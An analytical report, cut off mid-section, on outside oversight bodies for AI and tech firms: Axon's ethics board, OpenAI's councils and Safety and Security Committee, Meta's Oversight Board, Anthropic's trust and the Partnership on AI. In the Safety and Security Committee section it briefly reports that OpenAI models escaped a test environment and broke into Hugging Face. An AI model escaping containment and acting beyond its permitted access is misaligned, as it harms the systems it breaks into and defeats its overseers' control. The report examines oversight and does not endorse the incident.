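Axon sells Tasers, body cameras and software to police forces. It set up an AI Ethics Board in 2018, and by 2022 the board had 12 members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. Members received modest fees and held only two official meetings a year. They also saw products that the company was still considering, and could warn the public and legislators about them.

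In 2019 the board advised Axon against putting face recognition on police body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough, and Axon agreed. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said then that "current face matching technology raises serious ethical concerns", according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). He also cited the technology's limitations on body cameras. Axon therefore had a practical reason to wait, and may have given up little by following the advice.

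The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) later listed other successes. It reported that Axon had withdrawn a tool for collecting social media data, supported legislation on licence plate readers and set up a group of community leaders to comment on its products. It also acknowledged that Axon had sometimes rejected the members' advice. The members had an incentive to remember their years on the board as useful, but they had little reason to flatter Axon while publicly breaking with it.

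#### The Taser drone

For more than a year, Axon's board considered a plan to mount Tasers on drones. Axon wanted to begin with a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might save them from firing a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot. Members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also described the controls a responsible pilot would need and began work on a public report.

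On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to station in schools and other public places, where cameras and AI would watch for attackers. Fortune (2022) reported that the drone could ram the attacker if the Taser failed. According to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the board had never considered using the drones against mass shootings. Its members had also warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance, which the new plan depended on.

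Members pleaded with the company before the announcement, but it went ahead. On 6 June nine of the twelve resigned. They wrote that they could accept a purely advisory role, but that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them. Smith defended the announcement as a contribution to public debate about school safety. He denied that he was exploiting the shootings, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Axon had halted the project by the day the members announced their resignations.

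The vote in May had not stopped Axon, but the company halted its plan within days of most of the board publicly resigning. The plan had also alarmed many people outside the company, so the resignations may not have been the only cause. But they would have hurt Axon more than ordinary criticism, because it had chosen these experts and had been able to cite their approval. Advisers can resign only once, however, and after June 2022 Axon no longer had to consult nine of the people most likely to object to its next idea. The Markup reported in September 2023 that Axon had since bought a maker of military drones.

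Miles Brundage, one of the nine, later led the proposal for four levels of AI audit. Auditors with the access he recommends would have learned of the school plan even if Axon had not consulted them, but they could not have stopped it either.

#### The return to face recognition

Axon kept to the 2019 advice for about six years. On 3 December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. Up to 50 officers would take part, and the force would be the first in the world to try the system, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The trial was due to last until the end of the month.

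The cameras compared the faces of people near an officer with those of 6,341 people whom the police had already flagged. According to Malwarebytes, the software ran in the background and did not report matches to the officer wearing the camera. Police and Axon said that the system would delete images that matched nobody, and that Axon would not see the police database. These limits made the trial less intrusive than full use would be. A police superintendent said that the cameras would eventually alert officers to people wanted for serious crimes, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*.

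The office of Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy assessment only on the afternoon they unveiled the trial. Her office warned that it might not finish its review until the trial was over, according to an Edmonton Journal report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment*. The police maintained that they did not legally need her feedback at this stage, but McLeod disagreed.

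Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired Axon's ethics board, worried that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. In the same Associated Press story, Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and said it was not a product launch.

Axon did not necessarily break its word, because the board had objected in 2019 that face recognition was too unreliable and biased, and a company can reasonably reconsider a technology once it has improved. An outside board could have checked whether it had improved enough, but Axon's ethics board had lost three-quarters of its members over the drones. Greater accuracy would also not answer every objection, and it might make one problem worse. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reports that Gideon Christian, a law professor at the University of Calgary, argued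 that cameras introduced to hold police accountable would now "watch the public on the police's behalf".

Christian also criticized Axon by citing its 2019 commitment. The old advice was therefore of some use after the board was gone, because it gave critics a public standard, but it did not prevent the trial.

### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025, when the company was already under pressure over ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users. Becker's Behavioral Health reported in *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* that the council had eight members from institutions including Harvard, Stanford and Oxford. By June 2026, OpenAI's announcement listed six members, none from Stanford or Oxford, and did not explain the change.

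The council's members advise OpenAI on how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations and what protections users need. At their first session, held in person, OpenAI introduced them to the teams they would advise. The announcement doesn't mention pay or a right to publish. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the council has no authority over releases.

Some of the council's work has been uncontroversial. Before OpenAI formally created the council, it asked several future members which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seemed to be in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) credits the council with helping on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. Advice like this fits a product OpenAI already wanted to build, and following it gives the company something to show critics and regulators.

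The planned "adult mode" was different because the members didn't want OpenAI to build it. Sam Altman announced the plan on X hours after the company introduced the council, without warning his own staff, according to The Decoder. The council unanimously objected in January 2026, but before the objection became public, OpenAI had told the members that it planned to go ahead anyway. One member had warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense attachments to ChatGPT. The company continued the work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

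When OpenAI shelved the plan in late March, its engineers were struggling with both the faulty age check and models they had trained to avoid sexual content. When they added sexual material to the training data, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out, The Next Web reports. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, summarising the Financial Times, describes criticism from investors and resistance inside the company as decisive.

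The council's arguments may still have mattered. OpenAI announced that it would first study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, concerns close to the members' warnings. The members may have changed some minds, or their concern may only have been a more respectable public explanation than a poor filter and a small market. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

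The public knows about the members' objections only because the Wall Street Journal obtained an account of a private meeting. If the feature had launched quietly and the account had never leaked, OpenAI could have kept presenting the council as evidence that it cares about users.

### Anthropic's advisory councils

Some advisory councils are set up to assist a company rather than restrain it. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, whose members included the former US senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester and former senior defence and intelligence officials. Its stated tasks are largely to help the company serve government, for example by finding uses for its models in cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. Anthropic also appointed a group of economists that year to advise on its research into AI's economic effects.

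Former officials may well tell Anthropic that a proposed use of its models is dangerous or unlawful, and they would recognise some dangers its engineers would miss. But members who succeed at the council's main task will bring the company closer to a powerful customer, and they have no particular duty to the people that customer might use the models on. A company can describe both this council and DeepMind's reviewers as outside advice, so anyone counting advisory boards to measure oversight should first check what each board has to do.

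### Comparing the boards

| Board | Power to publish | Access | Advice followed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | Complete, with a required annual report | Wide within the unit, poor on Alphabet's plans | Security fixes, published contracts, more work with patients | DeepMind closed it when the unit moved to Google |
| Google's council | Google planned to publish summaries | None, as it never met | It gave no advice | Google dissolved it after nine days |
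| Axon's ethics board | Public reports | Products in development, but Axon bypassed it on school drones | No face recognition until the 2025 trial; social media tool withdrawn | Nine of its 12 members resigned |
| OpenAI's well-being council | None announced | Briefings and regular meetings | Parental controls; sexual content on hold for several reasons | Still active in 2026 |

These histories mostly fit the prediction that companies follow private advice when it requires little sacrifice. DeepMind could easily repair minor security flaws, and Axon gave up face recognition when it doubted that the technology would work well on body cameras. A private vote alone did not make either Axon or OpenAI abandon a product it badly wanted, and both stopped after other people had joined the opposition.

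These cases give less support to the prediction that companies will close or bypass boards that oppose them. Axon did bypass its board, but OpenAI kept one that had unanimously rejected its plan, and Google dissolved a council that had not opposed anything. DeepMind's reviewers lost their place five months after asking awkward questions about Alphabet, though a reorganisation explains that at least as well as retaliation. Four boards are too few to show whether the prediction holds, especially since they dealt with products as different as a hospital app and an armed drone.

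These four cases are also unusual, because journalists write about boards that collapse or quarrel with a company and have little reason to cover one that persuades an engineer to change a default setting. Axon's board helped to stop a social media tool that most people had never heard of. Fewer people would know about this, one of the board's clearest successes, if its members had not resigned and mentioned it in their resignation letter.

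Quiet failures are easy to miss. A board might meet for years and change nothing, without anyone caring enough to resign. Outsiders can detect this only if they can see what the board advised, when it did so, and what the company was planning at the time. DeepMind's reviewers left the best record of the four because they had to publish every year and chose to revisit their earlier recommendations, though they had only one chance to do so before DeepMind closed the panel.

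## Bodies with formal powers over a company

OpenAI's well-being council could object to an erotic chatbot but had no authority to stop one. A few groups do have written authority over a company that develops AI. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts, a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt the release of a model, and the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect company directors. Of these, the Oversight Board has published by far the most about how it uses its powers.

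### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Board in 2018, amid anger over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and over hate speech on its platform during the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Its members come from many countries and professions, and they rule on what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

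A case usually begins when Meta removes a user's post, or leaves up a post that somebody has reported. The user must exhaust Meta's appeals process before appealing to the Oversight Board, though Meta can also refer cases itself. The Board chooses which cases to hear, and its members then examine whether Meta's decision fitted the company's policies, values and human rights commitments (Oversight Board, 2024). Anyone may submit comments. Meta must carry out the Board's decision unless doing so could break the law. For example, in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the Board ruled in September 2026 that Meta should take down a deepfake of a local politician because it contained hate speech against refugees.

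Users and Meta submitted 558,235 cases to the Oversight Board in 2024, and the Board issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 cases, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Of these, 31 were summary decisions, short rulings on cases where Meta had already reversed itself. The Board reports that Meta has kept its promise to obey the binding decisions. This fits the expectation that companies will grant binding powers mainly over narrow matters, since restoring or deleting one post has almost no effect on Meta.

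The Board can affect many more people through its recommendations about Meta's rules and how the company enforces them. Meta can reject these recommendations, but it must respond to each one publicly within 60 days. It can agree in full or in part, promise to assess whether the recommendation is feasible, say that it already does what the Board recommends, or refuse. It then reports on its progress until it considers the matter closed.

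Meta pays for the Board through a trust. It committed $130 million when it launched the Board and another $150 million in 2022, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take back committed money if it dislikes a decision, and Board members serve fixed terms. But Meta can decline to add more money. In May 2026 it extended the funding by a year, through 2028. The Board did not disclose the amount, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026), although MediaPost puts it at $13 million.

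The trust therefore protects the Board from sudden punishment, but the Board still needs Meta's goodwill every few years. So far this dependence has not stopped it from criticizing Meta. In October 2026, five months after the extension, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) publicly complained of "recurring enforcement failures" in Meta's handling of elections. Meta had removed the account of an American protest movement, No Kings, and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president during an election campaign.

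#### The altered video

In February 2024 the Board ruled on a video that somebody had edited to suggest that US President Joe Biden was groping his adult granddaughter. He had placed an "I Voted" sticker on her chest. The Board's binding decision upheld Meta's choice to leave the video on Facebook. Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only videos that were made with AI and showed people saying things they had not said, and this video met neither condition.

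The Board advised Meta to extend the rule to audio, to footage of people doing things they never did, and to fakes made without AI. It also advised Meta to define the harms it was trying to prevent, and to label altered media that broke no other rule instead of removing it. Meta agreed to all of this in April and began labelling AI-generated and altered content in May.

During 29 days that October, users saw more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. They clicked on the labels to learn more about 6 million of the Facebook items (about 2 percent) and 13 million of the Instagram items (about 4 percent). These figures show that Meta built the system and that people came across it, but not whether anyone was less deceived, since people can read a label without clicking on it, or ignore it.

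The day after the Board published its decision, Meta announced that it would label AI-generated images from other companies' tools. It must have begun that project earlier, so some labelling would have happened without the Board. The Board's influence is easier to see in the rule on manipulated media, which Meta rewrote within months along the lines the Board had proposed.

The Board had asked Meta to attach its label to every identical copy of an altered video, and Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a public table of its responses, lists that advice as fully implemented. But in 2025, after a case about manipulated audio, the Board asked again for the same label on every copy, and Meta agreed only in part. In May 2026 Meta refused to write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content. It was still considering whether to use its "High Risk" labels on deceptive posts much more often,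 and whether to explain the penalties for users who fail to disclose that they have altered content.

#### Counting recommendations

The Board's staff look for published proof that Meta has followed a recommendation, rather than relying on Meta's word alone. Their results in August 2025 were as follows.

| Status of the recommendation | Number | Share of all 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Published information demonstrates full implementation | 60 | 19% |
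| Published information demonstrates partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta reports that it has done this, or already did, without publishing proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

The Board's headline figure was 74 percent of its recommendations "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". Only the first two rows, about a third of the total, are based on published evidence. A few months later, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's report on its first five years, omitted these qualifications and stated that Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. MediaPost repeated the figure.

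Meta uses a more generous measure, which includes recommendations it has only agreed to consider. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company writes that it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80 percent of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025.

Meta also decides when it has finished carrying out a recommendation. The Board often attaches a test to its advice so that both sides can tell when Meta has followed it. After Meta withdrew CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to track what was spreading on its platforms, the Board asked it to give former users access to the replacement within three weeks of applying. To pass the test, Meta had to list those users for the Board and show that at least 75 percent had received access in time. Meta described a new application portal, declined on privacy grounds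 to share the list, and marked the recommendation complete. The Board had also wanted a survey in which at least 75 percent of researchers agreed that they could continue their work with the new tool. Meta closed that recommendation too, citing its continuing conversations with users and a public log of improvements.

Meta and the Oversight Board both benefit from a high score. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, said the Board had become "an industry-leading model of independent oversight". In its five-year report, the Board offered the model to other platforms, though none had adopted it. It also admitted that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

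Some of the recommendations Meta followed were important. Meta used to treat the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", as praise for terrorism whenever a post applied it to a person on its list of dangerous individuals. It removed more content over this word than over any other. Meta dropped the rule on the Board's advice. Among posts with more than 50,000 views, the Board's analysts then found a 19.5 percent rise in the daily number containing the word. They compared the months before and after the change without a comparison group, so news from the Middle East could explain part of the rise.

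#### The overhaul of January 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would replace outside fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, a system in which users add context to each other's posts. Meta also relaxed its hate speech rules. According to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025), Meta removed restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and said it would stop scanning proactively for less severe violations. Zuckerberg complained of "too many mistakes and too much censorship", but Meta gave no data on its error rates.

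Public accounts don't establish whether Meta consulted the Board beforehand. Meta had no duty to do so, because the Board's binding power covers individual posts. In its decisions of April 2025, the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily, which suggests that it had not helped to plan them. Meta formally asked the Board for its opinion on Community Notes, but only on how to expand the system outside the United States. The Board accepted that request in November 2025, ten months after Zuckerberg's announcement.

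In April 2025 the Board issued 17 recommendations related to the overhaul, and Meta answered them that June. By August 2026 Meta listed ten as still "assessing feasibility" and had refused two. It had accepted the other five in full or in part but had completed only one, which was to add a word to its list of Polish slurs. The Board's main requests were among the ten. It had asked Meta to study how the new rules might harm gay and transgender people, immigrants and people in poorer regions, act on the findings, and report every six months.

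Meta would score 88 percent on these recommendations by the measure it uses for its 80 percent figure, because 15 of the 17 were accepted or under consideration. Yet Facebook users would notice hardly any difference. The score is misleading because a recommendation about a single word on a list counts as much as one to review the whole policy. A company can score well by accepting every easy recommendation and postponing every difficult one.

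Including work that Meta says it already does makes the problem worse, because in those cases Meta didn't have to change anything. The Board also chooses what to recommend, so it could raise its success rate by asking for more small clarifications, and a low rate might mean that it had asked for difficult things. Judging its influence would require sorting the recommendations by how much each would demand of Meta and looking separately at the most demanding ones.

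For years, Meta has not followed some of the Board's advice that would be expensive to carry out. After Brazil's October 2022 election, the Board called on Meta to develop and publish measures of how well its election work protects voters. In October 2026 the Board's co-chairs complained that Meta still published figures on its activity, such as the number of accounts it removed, but nothing that would let outsiders evaluate whether its enforcement worked.

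### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit still controls the company. In October 2025 OpenAI converted its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose with stockholders' interests. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, reviewed the change and agreed not to object in return for the promises listed in his *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

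Several promises concern the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI had given broad authority over safety in September 2024. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Its other members then were the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. All four were OpenAI directors, so the committee is closer to the company than Meta's Oversight Board.

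The committee must belong to the nonprofit, and the company must sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require safeguards and can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. On safety and security questions, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the financial interests of stockholders.

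As chair, Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get, and anything else they receive about safety. This should make the committee less likely to learn of a product too late. By late October 2026, OpenAI also had to have at least one other director who served only on the nonprofit's board. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

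OpenAI would have much more trouble abolishing this committee than Google had abolishing its advisory council. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, and must give him 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or surrenders its sole right to appoint the company's directors. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Schuett and colleagues expected many companies to refuse to share power in this way. OpenAI agreed when it wanted the attorney general's consent, which gave him leverage that ordinary advisers lack.

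#### How the committee has used its powers

Most of what the public knows comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He said there had been no pushback. None of the advisory boards achieved as much by their own authority, but the public still doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed in the meantime.

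Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers from two advocacy groups, reviewed the arrangement that September. The campaigners were not neutral, as they regard the restructuring as "a major loss for the public", but they checked each promise against public evidence. Of 20 commitments, they found OpenAI compliant with five, presumed compliance with eight more, and considered it partially compliant with one and potentially noncompliant with three. They could not yet judge the remaining three. They relied on so many presumptions because OpenAI has published so little. For example, OpenAI must give the attorney general the contract behind the committee's approval right, but it has not published the contract or explained how it interprets "safety and security".

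The campaigners' most serious concern was that the committee might not be able to do its job. They found no public evidence that its part-time members had any dedicated staff to help oversee the company. Kolter was still the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. The two directors OpenAI added in July joined both boards, and they run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The campaigners also pointed out that OpenAI had not updated its main safety framework since April 2025, so the framework contained nothing about the committee's power to stop a release.

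They also asked what the committee had known before OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The models were still in testing, so a veto over releases alone would not have prevented the attack. The committee also has authority over model development, so on paper it could have intervened earlier if someone had told it about the warning signs. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had.

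OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. In the Musk trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research. Taylor replied that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He may not have meant to describe the committee's authority, since the question was about research. But if OpenAI's managers see the nonprofit mainly as a source of grants, they may not think to bring it bad news.

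### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influence the company by choosing some of its directors, but they have no veto over individual models. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in September 2023, the trust holds a special class of stock that lets five trustees elect and remove directors. The number of directors they can elect rises in stages to a majority of the board, which Anthropic expected to happen within four years.

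Trustees cannot hold a financial stake in Anthropic. The company selected the first five, and trustees choose their successors in consultation with the company. Those successors serve one-year terms. The trustees elected Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent, to Anthropic's board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, in 2025.

Anthropic's stockholders can still override the trustees. A large enough supermajority can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority increases as the trustees gain control of more board seats. Anthropic did not say in 2023 how large the majority had to be. The company called this provision a failsafe for an experimental structure, and some such failsafe is sensible because trustees can make mistakes. But it leaves the trustees weakest when nearly all stockholders want the company to do something the trustees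 consider dangerous, which is when the public would most need them.

Electing directors is also a less direct power than blocking a release. Directors decide for themselves how to vote, and they get most of their information from the company's managers. A board with a majority of trust-elected directors could stop a dangerous project or approve everything the chief executive proposes. Outsiders would struggle to tell which it was doing, because companies seldom publish how their directors vote.

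### What an unused veto means

If a committee with the power to block releases went a year without blocking one, the public record would not show whether the veto had influenced the company. The company might have dropped its riskiest plans because it knew the committee would reject them, or the committee might have approved everything because it lacked the time, information or will to object.

The absence of vetoes is weak evidence about whether a committee is effective, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If an observer initially thinks a committee is equally likely to be effective or idle, the chance that it is effective starts at 50 percent. An effective committee would have an 80 percent chance of going a year without a veto, because the company rarely proposes anything it would reject. An idle committee would never veto anything. After a year without a veto, the observer should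 still think there is a 44 percent chance that the committee is effective.

Kolter's testimony shows that OpenAI's committee has acted, but the two formal delays could have been important or trivial. If OpenAI would have postponed the models anyway to fix a fault, the committee changed little. The lack of pushback could mean that the committee's reasons were convincing or that a short wait barely affected the company.

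The stockholders' power to override Anthropic's trustees is ambiguous for the same reason. The stockholders may never need to use it if the trustees, knowing it exists, avoid electing anyone the stockholders would strongly oppose.

Evidence from before a formal review could help to show whether the committee's power acts as a deterrent or simply goes unused. If engineers strengthened a safeguard because they expected the committee to ask about it, their messages and earlier drafts might show this. If a serious incident fell within the committee's authority and nobody told its members, that would suggest the committee had little power in practice. OpenAI could answer part of the question in its annual report by naming the two models that the committee delayed and describing what changed before their release.

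## How the Partnership on AI is organised and what it produces

The Partnership on AI's guidance is voluntary. The Partnership cannot delay a model's release, as OpenAI's safety committee can, or overrule a company, as Meta's Oversight Board can. Any influence it has must come from persuasion, or from a company's embarrassment at falling short of a document its own staff helped to write.

### A forum founded by competitors

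Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on 28 September 2016. The companies were rivals but wanted to establish and share best practices for AI, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Tech Giants Join Forces* (2017). The interim co-chairs were Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind founder who wanted his health unit's reviewers to "yell at us", and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research.

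The founders planned to work on fairness, privacy, transparency and the "trustworthiness, reliability, containment, safety, and robustness of the technology", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Joins Leading Civil Society Groups, Academics and Companies*. In their founding tenets, they promised that AI would benefit and empower as many people as possible. They also promised that members would oppose uses of AI that violated international conventions or human rights, but the tenets made no one responsible for deciding when a member had committed such a violation.

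At first only companies ran the Partnership. In January 2017 Apple joined the board, represented by Tom Gruber, one of the creators of its Siri assistant, along with six other new members, according to Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017). The six gave nonprofits as many seats as the companies had. They came from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the MacArthur Foundation, the University of California, Berkeley, an association of AI researchers, an economics institute and OpenAI, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. OpenAI counted as a nonprofit because it had no commercial arm at the time.

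Another 22 organisations had joined by May 2017. That October the Partnership hired its first executive director, Terah Lyons, a former White House technology adviser. Rebecca Finlay, who had been one of its directors, became chief executive in 2021.

### Membership and control

Any organisation can apply to become a partner, and the board must approve each application. Company partners make a charitable contribution every year. According to the Partnership on AI's *How We Work*, partners can attend quarterly meetings and workshops, sit on steering committees if invited, and join pilots, in which an organisation tries out a recommendation on its own systems and reports the results.

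None of this obliges a partner to follow the guidance. The Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page describes no penalty for ignoring it and no procedure for expelling partners. The bylaws might contain an expulsion procedure, since the board controls admission. The Partnership provides its governing documents on request. A dissatisfied partner can leave, as the digital rights group Access Now did in 2020.

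The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofit organisations. Google and DeepMind share one seat and alternate each year. At the end of 2025 the directors included people from companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from nonprofits such as the ACLU, the Ford Foundation and the Brookings Institution. Horvitz was the founding chair, and Jerremy Holland of Apple held the post until 2026. The Partnership on AI then appointed Jatin Aythora, who directs research and development at the BBC, as chair, with two vice-chairs, one from the bank Capital One and one from the nonprofit AI Equity Lab. None of the three works for a company that develops frontier models.

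Directors approve the overall strategy and research plan but are not supposed to decide what individual projects conclude. This rule should stop a company from using its board seat to soften a report that threatens its profits. Partners contribute to the work collectively, and the Partnership itself decides what to publish. In practice, this gives its staff a lot of responsibility, because they have to combine the views of competitors and critics into a single text.

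Outside experts also advise the staff through the SAIGE Council, which the Partnership set up in 2025. Its 13 members work in fields such as economics, philosophy and computer science. The Partnership announced that the Council would ensure its work met "the highest standards of independence and rigor". But Finlay chairs the Council, and its main task is to advise on her organisation's strategic plan, according to the Partnership's *SAIGE Council* page. The Council is therefore much like the advisory boards that companies appoint. Its first members included a Microsoft researcher and an OpenAI employee who has since left that company.

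The Partnership has grown steadily. An earlier version of its website listed more than 100 partners in 13 countries, over half of them nonprofits. In 2024, the Partnership reported 126 partners in 16 countries. By July 2026, it had more than 150 in over 20 countries, according to the Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026).

These totals give little indication of which AI developers take part. The partner list in the Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) has about 140 names, with separate entries for Google, its charitable arm Google.org and DeepMind. Anthropic is not on the list, and neither is Baidu, which in 2018 became the first Chinese company to join.

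### Who pays

Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft initially supported the Partnership with multi-year grants. Companies still provide 53 percent of its revenue and philanthropies the other 47 percent, according to the Partnership's latest figures. Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations and other donors, recently gave it a $500,000 grant.

The Partnership on AI has a small budget. In 2024 it had 28 employees, took in $9.0 million and spent $8.4 million, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026). In 2023 it raised $6.5 million and spent $8.0 million. Meta reportedly paid $13 million to extend its own Oversight Board by one year, more than the Partnership's total revenue in 2024.

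If the Partnership's 2024 revenue was split the same way as in the latest figures, companies gave it just under $5 million in total. No single company could close the Partnership as Google closed DeepMind Health's review panel, but together they could force it to lay off much of its staff by withdrawing that money, a negligible sum for any of the largest.

The Partnership tries to limit this influence by treating its main corporate funding as general support, which companies cannot reserve for particular projects. However, one of its published criteria for starting a new line of work is that partners are committed to it, and its examples of commitment are "funding, engagement". In December 2024 it also announced a fund with Microsoft to support a new group of AI experts. Companies can therefore help decide which subjects get a report, even if they don't interfere with its conclusions. The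 criterion makes sense because companies are more likely to use guidance on subjects they care about, but it could also steer staff away from subjects that companies would rather not discuss.

### How the foundation model guidance came about

The Partnership's best-known work on the most capable AI systems is its Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that others can build products on. The guidance began in 2022 with discussions in the Partnership's steering committee on safety-critical AI. These led to an April 2023 workshop, co-hosted by IBM, where dozens of experts began work on "industry-wide protocols", according to the Partnership's *PAI Is Collaboratively Developing Shared Protocols for Large-Scale AI Model Safety* (2023).

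Madhulika Srikumar, the Partnership's head of AI safety, led a working group that met through the summer. The Partnership's website for the guidance names 15 members. Eight worked for Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, five worked for research institutes and policy organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, and two were Partnership staff. More than 40 institutions took part in the wider process, so people outside the group could comment. But the group did not have the equal balance that the bylaws require on the board, and none of its 13 outside members came from a trade union or a group representing people harmed by AI.

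The Apple employee was Jerremy Holland, who also chaired the Partnership's board when the guidance came out. He may have been included only for his technical knowledge. Directors are not supposed to decide the substance of individual projects, but this rule evidently did not prevent the board's chair from helping to write the guidance.

The Partnership published the guidance on 24 October 2023, a week before the British government's first AI safety summit, and invited public comments until the following January. Senior people at Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Intel praised it in the press release (Partnership on AI, 2023), but none promised that their company would follow it. The guidance came with a disclaimer that it did not represent the views of the contributors or their organisations, so OpenAI, for example, could help write a recommendation without endorsing it.

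#### What it recommends

The guidance contains 22 guidelines, which cover research and development, preparation for release, monitoring after release, and effects on society. How many apply depends on how capable a model is and how its developer plans to release it. Developers use a website to select one of three model types and one of four release types, and the site then shows the relevant guidelines. Most guidelines have "baseline" practices, which are the suggested minimum, and "recommended" practices, which go further.

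*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), published by the Partnership on AI, contains 22 guidelines for developers. Ten apply to a company that makes its music generator freely available to download. The company should test the model for bias and misuse, publish the main inputs used to build it, such as the computing power and type of training data, and pay its data labellers more than their local living wage. All 22 apply to a frontier model that customers can reach only through a controlled service. That model's developer should also publish its testing plans before development begins, let outside researchers test the model, and report any severe risks to jobs. The guidance recommends that developers restrict access to frontier models at first and release them in stages.

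The definition of a frontier model covered models that went significantly beyond the current state of the art, so GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, appeared only as an example of the middle category. But developers were also supposed to consider features such as whether a model could act directly in the real world, and any one of these could be enough to qualify it. The AI agents that companies were selling by 2026 can do this, so many of today's leading products would belong in the top category.

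Some recommendations are precise enough for an outsider to check. For example, a journalist could compare a data labeller's pay with the local living wage. Others give developers a lot of discretion. The list of a frontier model's ingredients "can include" its computing power and training data, and the developer may withhold information that would be dangerous to share. This exception is reasonable because some test results could help an attacker, but a company could also use it to hide embarrassing information.

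The guidance treats outside scrutiny similarly. For a frontier model released for research, the minimum includes giving external researchers enough access, time and computing power to test it before deployment. If every developer had followed this advice, reviewers would have had fewer of the complaints they were still making in 2026. The guidance makes independent audits optional and describes robust auditing as "an open challenge".

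#### What the public comments changed

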